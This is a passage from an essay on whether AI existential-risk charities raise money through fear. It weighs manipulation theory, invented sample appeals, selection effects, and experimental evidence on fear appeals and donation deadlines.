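People often confuse this charge with a complaint about AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, began with American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and answered the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argued that AI companies distract attention in a new way, by talking constantly about possible future risks. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, similarly complained that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get very rich.

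Most of the incentives on Ng's list are commercial. Investors may reason that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot, and large companies can use fear to press for rules that burden smaller rivals and the developers of freely available models. A charity that wants governments to ban the product gains nothing when people take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". Even if the charge against companies were entirely right, it would not be evidence against MIRI, which wants every company to stop.

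The two charges overlap in places. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that organisations warning about AI have backing from allies of Anthropic, and those ties will grow stronger if much of the money pledged by Anthropic staff reaches the field. One way to judge whether the ties have changed a group's message is to check whether the group still demands things that would hurt Anthropic. The charges also overlap in the appeals themselves. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, supports its request for donations with warnings from AI experts. When the experts a charity quotes work for companies that sell AI, readers may reasonably suspect that the warnings are sales talk, though this is no reason to doubt the charity's honesty.

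### When does frightening someone become manipulation?

Valentine wrote that the community around LessWrong had tried for about two decades to "frighten people into action". The action was usually to donate money and help frighten others in the same way. Valentine allowed that this strategy makes sense when a house is burning, but argued that if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, the people inside end up scared, exhausted and still sinking. The accusation doesn't require that anyone lied, only that donors give because they are afraid and fundraisers want them to be.

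Raising money through fear isn't in itself manipulation. A doctor who shows a smoker a picture of a diseased lung wants the smoker to be afraid, and few people would object. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) makes a similar point about graphic warnings against smoking or texting while driving, which aren't obviously manipulative even when they tell viewers nothing new. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Some define it as hidden influence, but nagging and guilt trips are done openly. Others define it as pressure short of coercion, which covers nagging but not Iago, who deceives Othello without pressuring him.

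This section uses a definition of manipulation that the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls the account built on it the most influential. For Noggle, a belief goes wrong when it is false, attention when it dwells on what matters less to the choice, and an emotion when it doesn't fit the situation. To manipulate people is to try to make them go wrong, by the manipulator's own standards, in one of these ways. By this definition, an appeal that raises fear isn't manipulative if the writer thinks the facts warrant that much fear.

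Three invented letters show how this works. Suppose the director of a small charity agrees with the invented forecaster introduced earlier, who gives AGI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, an even chance by the end of 2032 and a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Her sober letter goes like this:

> We think AGI is about as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2032. If it does, we think there is roughly a one in ten chance that everyone on Earth will die. Many well-informed people think the risk is much lower. We have enough money to last until September, and your gift would pay for our researchers after that.

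The letter may frighten a reader, but it isn't manipulative. The director believes every figure in it, and it focuses on what a donor needs to know: how large the danger is, how uncertain the danger is, and how the money will be used. If her one-in-ten estimate is far too high, she has made a mistake about AI and passed it on in good faith.

Her selective letter is shorter:

> AGI could arrive within two years. Leading experts have warned that it could cause human extinction. We are one of the few groups working to prevent this, and we need your help today.

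She believes all of this too, but a reader will probably come away thinking that extinction within two years is a serious prospect. Her own estimate of the chance that AGI arrives by 2028 and then causes extinction is 1.5 per cent. If she left out the numbers so that readers would overestimate the danger, she tried to give them a belief she thinks is false, and the letter is manipulative.

Suppose instead that the fundraiser wants only to lead donors to a conclusion she thinks is true, that they should give, and leaves out "85 per cent chance of no AGI by 2028" because she fears it would wrongly put them off. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation. The persuader sincerely holds a view but deliberately withholds a true fact that the listener might count against it, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect the silence. Breakey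 argues that this is usually wrong because it takes the decision out of the listener's hands. It can also backfire, since people who later discover the fact will resent the omission and trust the persuader less.

The selective letter has two possible defences. The first is lack of space. Breakey accepts that a writer with little room may put her strongest points first, so a short email can leave out facts that a 3,000-word fundraising page should include. This defence is weaker for a series of emails, and a writer who buries the missing fact in a footnote so that nobody will see it has still suppressed it. The second defence is that everybody knows fundraising letters are one-sided. This works for an outright campaign group, but much less well for a charity that also presents itself as a research institute, because readers may reasonably expect it to tell them about the evidence on both sides.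 Many AI risk charities do both research and campaigning. Breakey suggests asking whether the tactic would still work if the audience knew about it. The director's letter would probably fail that test if it told readers that she had left out the charity's probabilities because they made people less likely to give.

The countdown letter drops any pretence of informing the reader:

An appeal open to the charge of raising money through fear might tell a parent that AGI could arrive before their six-year-old daughter turns nine, and that she may one day ask what they did while there was still time. It might then set a midnight deadline 31 hours away and say that the parent must give by then or live with having done nothing.

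The letter fails on all three counts. The 31 hours are the time left in the charity's drive, but the letter suggests they are the time left to save the child. It focuses on the daughter and leaves out what the charity would do with the money. The guilt it provokes would be appropriate only if declining to give $50 were a serious wrong, which the director doesn't believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that making people feel guilty may not be manipulative when what they plan to do really is seriously immoral. The director could fix the deadline with one honest sentence, for example that a matching offer ends at midnight and the matching donor will keep the money if the drive falls short.

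A more extreme director is harder to judge. Suppose she is certain that AGI will kill everyone in 2028 and that any gift could be the one that prevents it. Terror and guilt then fit the facts as she sees them, so most of the countdown letter is sincere by Noggle's definition. Some philosophers instead ask whether the reader's beliefs and emotions are in fact faulty, whatever the writer thinks. By that standard, she manipulates her readers if she is wrong about AI. But nobody could tell whether she was wrong until the danger had arrived or passed, so the writer's own beliefs are a more usable test for an appeal. The midnight deadline is manipulative by either standard, because even the most frightened director knows that AGI doesn't depend on when her drive closes.

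None of the real appeals described so far is a countdown letter. MIRI's deadline was a real condition of its donation match, and MIRI was open about its reserves in the appeal. PauseAI US's headline, "Help Us Pause AI Before It's Too Late", resembles a one-line version of the selective letter, though this is more excusable in a headline.

The definition also helps in judging the polling that worries Ng. Testing which true message persuades people best is ordinary communication. But the political theorist Keith Dowding argues that honest persuaders should appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. A charity would break this rule if it feared extinction but campaigned against the environmental harm of data centres, which it thought was small, because that message polled better. It would break the rule even if it checked its facts carefully and used calm wording.

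### The selection argument

The selection argument accuses nobody. It goes in four steps:

1. People who study AI risk differ widely in how alarmed they are.
2. The more alarmed ones attract more money and attention.
3. Money and attention let them hire, publish and recruit, so their share of the field grows.
4. After some years the field sounds much more alarmed than the people who have studied the question, though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

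A field can become more alarmed because its alarmed group grows faster than the rest. If 20 people in a field of 100 are very alarmed, and that group grows by 50 per cent a year and the rest by 10 per cent, then after five years there will be about 152 alarmed people and 129 others. The alarmed share will have risen from 20 per cent to 54 per cent. The growth rates are invented, but they illustrate how this shift can happen even if everyone is honest, whereas the other two accusations depend on whether individuals are honest.

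Ng has also seen individuals begin with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. Once they have taken a few steps, commitment and consistency bias, the wish to stay in line with what one has already said, keeps them going. Valentine suggests that some very bright people carry distress from early childhood that they can't recognise as their own, and that it affects how they see the world. In this theory, when they gather, they reflect one another's horror back, which feels a little like comfort, and so the group moves towards agreeing on doom. Valentine wasn't sure that any of this was happening and admitted that it would be hard to disprove. Valentine also thinks that the danger from AI is real, and that distressed people can point to real dangers. The theory, if correct, would explain why a warning sounds desperate, but it wouldn't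 show whether the warning is true.

Neither Ng nor Valentine offers any numbers, and the evidence on money is mixed. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled a few years after it turned to warning the public, but some of the most alarmed groups have struggled to raise money. Stop AI had almost no money, PauseAI US got nothing from the main 2024 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and eight funders turned down the Center for AI Policy in the year it closed. If lukeprog's account is right, the largest funder has been paying mostly for quiet work. A proper test would compare how alarmed each group was in a given year with how much money it received over the next few years, and would include groups that later closed.

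Competition for attention probably favors alarm far more strongly than competition for money does. Coxon's resignation reached a wider audience than any colleague who stayed at Anthropic could have reached by saying the risk was tolerable. Safety groups have also started to buy attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that they were signing up content creators to warn of AI's dangers. The newspaper also reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. This needn't conflict with the odds that Axios reported, because experts who reject "imminent" may still accept a 10 per cent chance over a longer period. But drift is hard to measure, because one would first have to know what informed people think on average, and that depends on whom one asks and how one words the question.

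Selection works in the other direction too. AI companies pay far better than charities, and they have little reason to hire people who think their products should not exist. Someone who studies the risk, decides it is small and leaves for other work will rarely find a funder for essays saying so. So the people who work on AI risk are mostly those who found it alarming. This doesn't suggest they are wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

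Small donors see the most skewed sample of appeals. A large funder can ask for applications and read the dull ones, but someone with $50 to give mostly sees the appeals that have spread furthest. Those are likely to be the most frightening ones, even if most charities write soberly. Small donors can partly correct for this by choosing a cause first and then looking up several groups that work on it, including ones whose appeals never reached them.

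## What experiments show about fear and deadlines in fundraising

Silva argues against AI risk charities on the assumption that alarm wins over more people than it puts off, and fundraisers who write alarming letters to bring in more gifts assume the same. Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly about health, and economists have run field experiments on deadlines in charity appeals. Almost none of this work concerns AI, so most of the evidence below is by analogy.

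### Fear and the belief that one can act

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, set out the extended parallel process model in 1992, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. It describes what happens in the mind of someone who has just read a message about a threat and a recommended act:

1. She judges the threat: how bad it would be, and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems minor or remote, she stops paying attention and does nothing.
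2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges the recommended act: whether she is able to do it, and whether it would work.
3. If she thinks she can do it and it would work, she tries to control the danger. She changes her mind, her plans or her behaviour.
4. If she thinks she can't do it, or that it would be useless, she tries to control her fear instead. She avoids the subject, denies the danger, or gets angry with people who she feels are manipulating her.

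*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) recounts how American health officials announced in 1988 that 80 million households should test for radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they thought their own homes were safe.

Witte also describes a "critical point", at which the threat begins to outweigh the reader's belief that she can do something about it. A more frightening message produces more action up to that point, but beyond it the reader gives up and turns to managing her fear. Someone who thinks nothing will help reaches that point at once, while someone who is confident in the remedy never does. If the message doesn't mention a remedy, readers rely on past experience and existing beliefs to judge whether anything will help.

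After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll near two French nuclear sites in which only 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident. 40 per cent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43 per cent asked about prevention and the effects of radiation. These people were much like an AI risk charity's donors, since they relied mostly on others to deal with the danger.

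### What the 2015 meta-analysis measured

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study was an experiment in which one group saw a frightening message and the other saw a milder one, a neutral one or nothing. The experimenters measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged these into one score for each sample.

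The average effect was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. This means the average person in the frightened group scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

| Comparison | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
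| Message says the reader can act, or that acting works | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message doesn't say so | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Message asks for a single act | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Message asks for a repeated act | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Very frightening against moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

These results support half of Witte's model. Messages that gave people a reason to think they could act worked about twice as well as messages without one. But the messages without one still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message that reliably backfired. These last two findings are weaker evidence against Witte than they appear, because Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message included a reassuring statement, while Witte's model depends on whether readers believe they can act.

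Individual experiments did backfire, some badly. In a 1966 study of 52 smokers, the more frightening message had a large effect in the wrong direction (d = −1.57). Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated that about 85 per cent of the variation between samples came from real differences rather than chance, so the average effect of 0.29 is a poor guide to what any one letter will do.

The comparison most relevant to countdown-style appeals is between very frightening and moderately frightening messages. The very frightening ones did not have a detectably larger effect. Only 21 samples allowed this comparison, and the interval is wide enough to include a meaningful gain or loss.

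Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021) describes a camp that thinks they provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours their use.

### From health to donations

Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health, and 145 consisted of university students. Participants were about 23 years old on average. The effect was about the same outside health (0.31), which is somewhat reassuring for anyone applying it to charity. But in the 13 samples on the environment or society, the topics closest to AI risk, the effect was 0.24, and the lower end of the interval was 0.02.

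Donating also costs money, unlike reporting an attitude or intention. A 2024 review of frightening messages about vaccination, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour. It counted who got a tetanus vaccine after seeing a flipchart with or without frightening content, and found no difference. Tannenbaum and colleagues had many more measures of behaviour, but their combined score mixes these with opinions.

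The experiment in their collection closest to fundraising may be Shelton and Rogers's 1981 study of appeals to help. Frightening messages had effect sizes of 0.85 and 0.26 in two groups of 56 people, but the experimenters measured only what people intended to do.

The health results can suggest how large an effect on giving might be. Tannenbaum and colleagues convert between d and odds by treating the logarithm of the odds ratio as 1.81 times d. If 1 per cent of people give in response to a calm email, an effect of 0.29 would raise that to about 1.7 per cent, an effect of 0.21 to about 1.5 per cent, and an effect of 0.43 to about 2.2 per cent. These gains would matter a great deal to a charity, but the calculation assumes that fear affects giving as much as it affects opinions, and the vaccination review is a reason to doubt that.

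### Asking for $50 to prevent extinction

Suppose a charity writes that AI may kill everyone within a few years and asks for $50. Even with a threat this severe, the reader may feel that it has little to do with her, like the householders who ignored radon. A short timeline helps the fundraiser here because "this may happen while your children are at school" makes the risk more personal than "this may happen one day". In the meta-analysis, messages that stressed only the severity of a threat did not reliably change behaviour (interval −0.08 to 0.42), but messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did (0.24 to 0.63).

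The reader then judges the remedy. Giving $50 is easy, and frightening messages are best at prompting single acts like this. But she will probably doubt whether it would work. Quitting smoking greatly lowers a person's own risk of lung cancer, whereas $50 to MIRI pays for a little over three minutes of its projected 2026 budget, and the donor will never find out whether those minutes made any difference.

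A short timeline also makes the remedy look less effective. A health campaign can make a disease sound more dangerous without making the vaccine sound weaker. But if AGI is two years away instead of twenty, the danger is closer and the charity has less time to prevent it, so the same fact increases the reader's fear and lowers her confidence in the remedy. Witte's example of someone who manages her fear instead of the danger is a person who thinks it is too late to do anything about skin cancer. Under her model, moving the date closer should increase donations up to a point and then reduce them.

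That point will differ between readers. Someone who has seen campaigners win a ban may read "two years" as a reason to give at once, while someone who thinks companies always get their way may read the same words, feel sick and close the tab.

A charity can move the critical point by saying what donations like the reader's have achieved. *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, the donation page of the linked groups AIGSI and AISGF, opens with the danger and then adds, "It's working; we should do more of it." In Witte's terms, this would be the reassuring half of a fear appeal. The reassurance is only as good as the evidence behind it, and a charity that exaggerates what $50 can do misleads donors as much as one that exaggerates the danger.

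People may also donate to manage their fear. A frightened reader can give $50, feel that she has done her part and avoid the subject from then on. Her gift looks the same as $50 from a donor who stays engaged, so an experiment would have to follow donors for a year or more to tell the two apart.

### Do short deadlines raise more money?

A deadline hurries people without necessarily frightening them. *Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2014) reports a 2013 experiment with about 62,000 past donors to DanChurchAid, a large Danish charity. Every email told the same story about a hungry boy who hunts rats for food, but the researchers randomly varied how long people had to respond. An anonymous donor, whose money came from the research budget, would add 10 kroner (about $2) for each person who gave by email before the deadline, and 5 kroner for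 each who gave by text message.

| Group | People | Number who gave | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, 3 days | 8,732 | 31 (0.36%) | 169 kroner |
| Email, 10 days | 8,704 | 30 (0.34%) | 182 kroner |
| Email, 10 days and a reminder | 8,721 | 46 (0.53%) | 349 kroner |
| Email, 34 days | 2,900 | 9 (0.31%) | 417 kroner |
| Text, until midnight next day | 14,871 | 583 (3.9%) | 25 kroner (fixed) |
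| Text, 3 days | 14,882 | 583 (3.9%) | 25 kroner (fixed) |
| Text, 34 days | 3,302 | 115 (3.5%) | 25 kroner (fixed) |

The length of the deadline made no detectable difference to how many people gave. The short text-message deadlines brought in about 13 per cent more gifts than the long one, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The experiment therefore rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

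Shorter deadlines didn't shift the timing much either. Most donors gave on the day the message arrived, whatever their deadline. Among those with 34 days to answer a text, only 11 per cent of gifts came after the first three days and none in the last two weeks. Damgaard and Gravert call this "now or never", meaning that people give immediately or forget.

MIRI's gifts showed the opposite pattern, with a late surge, but differences between the two cases could explain this. Damgaard and Gravert chose early summer to avoid Christmas and the end of the tax year. A Danish donor who missed the deadline cost the charity $2, while MIRI's donors could see that a large match was at risk. MIRI's average gift was also thousands of dollars, a sum people usually think about for longer. The Danish result is probably a better guide to how someone with $50 to give will behave.

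Longer deadlines did go with larger gifts by email. In Aarhus BSS's *Longer deadlines make people donate more money*, a university news release, Damgaard suggests that people who feel hurried agree to give quickly but give less in exchange. That is plausible, but in the 2014 paper the finding rests on the nine donors in the 34-day email group. The paper also lists that group's total as 1,650 kroner, or 183 kroner each, which would remove the effect. The higher average it reports fits its other figures, so the total is probably a mistake, but nine gifts are too few to plan a campaign around. The journal version, by Damgaard and Gravert (2017), covers about 53,000 people, which matches the original sample without the reminder group, and again reports no effect on the number of donors.

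Every group in the Danish experiment had a deadline, so the results don't show whether a charity should set one at all. Damgaard and Gravert cite an experiment by Huck and Rasul in which people with a four-week deadline behaved no differently from people whose letter didn't mention one. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) invited people to fill in an online survey that would earn a donation for charity, and gave them a week, a month or no deadline. The response rate was highest with no deadline and lowest with a month. The researchers suspect that people with a month felt free to put the survey off and then forgot about it. Participants gave time instead of money, so the study is less directly comparable to a donation appeal.

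All these experiments varied the closing date of an offer, as in "the match ends on Friday". None varied how near the danger was, so they did not test the urgency of claims like "AGI may be two years away".

### Repeated requests and lost donors

The reminder was the only treatment in the Danish experiment that clearly brought in more gifts. The charity sent it three days before the ten-day deadline, and 46 people gave instead of 30. The average gift was larger too, but with so few donors, one or two very large gifts could explain that.

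The reminder also made recipients 1.6 percentage points more likely to leave the mailing list, an increase of about 75 per cent. About 3 per cent of people given short deadlines by text message unsubscribed, compared with 1.5 per cent of those given the long deadline. For email, the length of the deadline had no significant effect on unsubscribing.

For every 1,000 people, the reminder brought in about two extra gifts and lost the charity 16 subscribers. If those 16 would otherwise have received four emails a year and given at the usual rate of 0.4 per cent, the charity would lose about one gift every four years, so the reminder would leave it with more gifts overall for about eight years. People answer texts more often, so losing 16 text subscribers would mean losing about 2.5 gifts a year. The short deadline brought in at most about four extra gifts per 1,000 people, and possibly none,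 so the charity would be worse off within two years.

This leaves out the people who stay on the list but stop opening the messages. It also treats all donors alike. At a charity like MIRI, losing one of its few dozen large donors over an irritating email could cost more than a round of reminders raised.

Damgaard and Gravert link the unsubscribing to earlier experiments on people who avoid being asked to give. Some shoppers left a supermarket by a less convenient door to avoid passing a charity collector. Damgaard and Gravert also note that being asked too often is among the main reasons people stop giving to an organisation.

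### Pressure in political emails

American political campaigns apply far more pressure than this. Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations during the 2020 election cycle. They counted six tactics for getting people to open messages, three of them deceptive. In an early draft based on the first 100,000 emails, the median sender used at least one of the tactics 43 per cent of the time, according to GESIS's *New research project reveals manipulative practices in political emails*.

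MediaPost's *Political Email Campaigns Use 'Devious' Fundraising Tactics, Princeton Study Finds* reported that the tactics included "From" lines that make an email look like part of an ongoing conversation. The Cyber Post, a much weaker source, lists countdown timers, fake deadlines and fake fundraising goals.

Mathur and colleagues counted how often campaigns use these methods but did not measure how much money the methods raise. Their wide use is some evidence that campaign staff think they work. But many campaigns end on election day, so annoying donors matters less to them than to most charities, which hope to ask the same people again next year.

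A charity director who expects AGI within two years is in a position closer to the campaign's. The shorter her timeline, the less she expects to lose by using up her donors' patience now, so sincere belief gives her more reason to press hard. If she is wrong about the date, she will still need those donors.

### Tests of AI risk messages

On 11 March 2026, MIRI's Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes at a Harvard book event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched the two sets of answers for 89 of about 180 people. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies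 went largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from ranges up to 20 points wide. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

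These results are decent evidence that an hour of argument can alarm people who are new to the subject, but much weaker evidence about fundraising. There was no comparison group, the speaker helped write them up, and people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares note that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher estimates afterwards. They also asked only about the threat, not about whether anything could be done about it, so on Witte's model the newcomers might have gone on to give money or to stop thinking about AI.

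If the pattern among newcomers holds generally, frightening arguments should work better for attracting new supporters than for raising more money from existing ones. Most people on a charity's mailing list have already heard the argument, and the audience members who knew the subject well barely responded.

AIGSI and AISGF report results from their own advertising and from a chatbot that argues that AI is dangerous. About 5 per cent of people who see their long Reddit adverts click on them, compared with a benchmark of 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. Chatbot users who answered a follow-up question placed themselves, on average, nearly halfway towards "Completely changed my mind". These users had chosen both to talk to the chatbot and to answer the question, and clicking on an advert is very different from donating. The groups collect data on which arguments persuade which kinds of people, but they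 publish no comparison of donations from appeals with different wording.

The British study that Ng described compared messages that differed in the kind of harm they mentioned, not in how soon it would come. So the Harvard survey, the advertising figures and Ng's account of the British study don't show what happens to donations when an AI risk group changes its wording or names a nearer date. A charity that says its urgent appeals work better than calm ones needs to support that claim with its own test.

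Such a test would be hard for most of these groups to run. Suppose 0.4 per cent of people give after a calm email, as in Denmark, and 0.6 per cent give after an urgent one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a charity would need about 19,500 people in each group. MIRI's December drive had about 350 donors in all. Researchers could instead pay volunteers $10 each and let them keep it or give it to an AI risk charity. If 40 per cent gave after the calm message and 50 per cent after the urgent one, about 385 people in each group would be enough. But people are often more generous with money from a researcher than with their own.

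## Whether sincere belief makes an urgent appeal honest

Even if a large enough test showed that urgent appeals raise more money than calm ones, it would leave open whether they are honest. The usual defence of them is about honesty, and it goes like this:

1. A fundraiser believes that AI may cause a catastrophe soon.
2. Someone deciding whether to give would want to know this.
3. If the fundraiser leaves it out or softens it, the donor will think the danger is smaller or further off than the fundraiser believes.
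4. So the fundraiser may say it plainly, and perhaps has a duty to.

### Three people who argue for plain warnings

After claiming in their book that superintelligence would kill everyone, Yudkowsky and Soares add: "We do not mean that as hyperbole. We are not exaggerating for effect." MIRI quoted this in its December 2025 appeal and repeated in its closing lines that the default outcome is lethal. The two quoted sentences assure readers that the claim is sincere, but the evidence that it is true has to come from the rest of the book. The claim is also conditional on someone building superintelligence, and it gives no date. Someone could accept it and expect superintelligence in 2090, so it supports an alarming appeal better than an urgent one.

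In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published a few months before the book, Soares urged people to "say what they actually believe about AI dangers, loudly and often". He was mainly addressing people who work on AI policy, but his reasons apply to fundraisers too. Besides valuing honesty, he thinks softened warnings fail. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest worry any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official worried that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, in a process that could start within three years.

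Soares also cites SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. Legislators weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. "People can often tell when you're being fishy," he wrote. He admitted that the events fit both views and so couldn't settle the argument.

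Soares's better evidence is the response to the book. He thinks the authors approached seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He acknowledges that most of the people they asked who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, and that famous people seldom answered cold emails. This is some evidence that blunt warnings don't repel serious people, but the reactions of a few dozen eminent readers are weak evidence of how a mailing list would respond. The post also ended by asking readers to pre-order the book, so he was making an appeal himself.

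One of his suggestions would be misleading in a donation letter. He recommends asking doubters what they think they know that the Nobel laureates, lab heads and most-cited researchers don't. By his own account, those people say there is "a real issue here", which is a much weaker claim than that everyone will die. A fundraiser who puts their names next to the stronger claim implies support they never gave.

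Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveying AI experts about the future of AI, wants to tell the public how much harm unchecked AI development could do. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she wrote that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation, because the harm from overregulation is tiny by comparison. She compared people who fear that a halt would last forever to someone on fire who won't let you put the fire out in case they can never get warm again. She also disagreed with colleagues who treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that is dangerous to awaken.

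If warning the public is fairly safe and silence may be disastrous, charities should warn people. The same reasoning could tempt a fundraiser to exaggerate a 10 per cent chance into "will", since an over-alarmed donor loses $50 and an under-alarmed world loses everything. Grace doesn't suggest exaggerating, and the argument for warning people doesn't need it. A reader who hears of a 10 per cent chance of extinction can see for herself that preventing it might be worth $50. A fundraiser who inflates the chance because the stakes are high counts the stakes twice, once in the probability and once in the outcome.

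### What sincerity leaves out

The defence begins with what a fundraiser believes, but a donor also needs to know whether that belief is well founded. A director might sincerely give AGI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2028 without ever having checked how her past forecasts turned out. A cynic at another charity might think the subject is nonsense but copy his figures from a forecaster with an excellent record. His letter would be insincere but probably more accurate than hers.

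Calibration, the fit between stated probabilities and outcomes, can be measured only over many forecasts. AGI will arrive at most once, so a donor can't tell from the outcome alone whether "30 per cent by 2028" was a good estimate. She has to look at the forecaster's record on other questions.

Sincere beliefs also have causes other than evidence. Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, admitted to being "very strongly motivated by the type of guy I'd be" for holding a given belief. Masley is upbeat, likes markets and technology, and is drawn to whatever view of AI is furthest from the Unabomber's. That inclines him towards optimism, and a gloomier person may be equally inclined towards doom. Salary matters too, since a director whose donors give because time is short would undermine her own budget if she decided that it wasn't. Her friends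 may share her view, and if the selection argument is right, many people who would have disagreed with her have left the field or never joined it. She can still be perfectly sincere. A donor could ask whether she has ever published a change of mind that was bad for fundraising, such as a longer timeline.

Donors would want to know that a charity expects disaster soon, but they would also want to know how likely the charity thinks it is, whether other informed people disagree, and how much money the charity already has. If a fundraiser names a near date because donors would want to know it, she should give the odds for the same reason.

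Leaving a belief out of an appeal misleads donors only sometimes. If MIRI had asked for money for "AI policy research" without mentioning extinction, donors would have misunderstood what they were paying for. PauseAI doesn't mislead anyone by asking for help with hall rental and giving no date for AGI, because its name and its protests make its views plain. Forethought is a harder case, because its fundraising page omitted its founders' view that AGI might come soon. Nothing on the page was false, but some donors might have given more, or sooner, had they known. Understating a forecast is worse than omitting it. A charity that thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in two but writes of "some risk" gives donors a false idea of its views.

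The defence shows that a charity may state an alarming belief, and sometimes must. This duty does not cover how hard the charity presses donors. Honesty may require it to publish its timeline, but never to send repeated emails or make parents feel guilty. Soares makes a similar distinction in a footnote, saying that by cowardice he means the content of a message and not its tone, and he accepts that perceived arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. A commenter on the forum version of his post objected to phrases such as "we can all agree" because they pressure the listener, and preferred statements that leave people free to disagree.

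### Four invented appeals

The directors of the four charities below all sincerely fear AI.

One fundraiser gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and she tells donors so: "We think AGI is as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2028. Most forecasters we follow expect it later, and we put one chance in five on 2040 or after." This is honest, and it will still have been honest if AGI hasn't arrived by then, since she gave that outcome a 50 per cent chance. She may be badly wrong, but she has told readers that most forecasters disagree, and those who trust the majority can discount her letter or give elsewhere.

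A director whose median estimate for AGI is 2045 opens her letter with "Time is running out." Most readers will think she means a few years. She may have a good reason for the phrase: a government may be about to fix its AI rules, her research may need 20 years, or she may think a 10 per cent chance of AGI before 2030 is enough reason to hurry. She could give any of these reasons in one sentence, and readers could then judge it. If she instead opens with "We think AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2045" and the letter no longer seems urgent, then the old opening was persuading people by suggesting a date she doesn't believe in.

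The third charity puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 10 per cent, but its letter reads, "AGI will be here by 2028. We have two years." This is the least honest of the four, because the director's own figures make it nine times as likely that AGI won't have arrived by then. A 10 per cent chance is enough to act on, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely, but it doesn't justify telling donors that AGI will arrive. If she wrote ten letters about ten unrelated dangers, each with a 10 per cent chance, and presented every one as certain, about nine would look like false alarms even though her forecasts were good.

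In the last case nobody sets out to mislead. The charity's five staff put the chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70 per cent. A researcher drafts the sentence "We think there is a serious chance that AGI will cause a catastrophe." A communications officer shortens it to "AGI will cause a catastrophe" because the qualification sounds weak, and the letter goes out that way. Even the most worried member of staff is less certain than that. The officer may sincerely have thought she was tightening the prose, but her sincerity doesn't make the appeal honest, because the letter no longer matches anyone's belief. The director could show the final text to the researcher before sending it, or print the whole range from 5 to 70 per cent. The range would be more informative to donors than the average, 29 per cent, because it shows how much the staff disagree.

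### Betting on the end of the world

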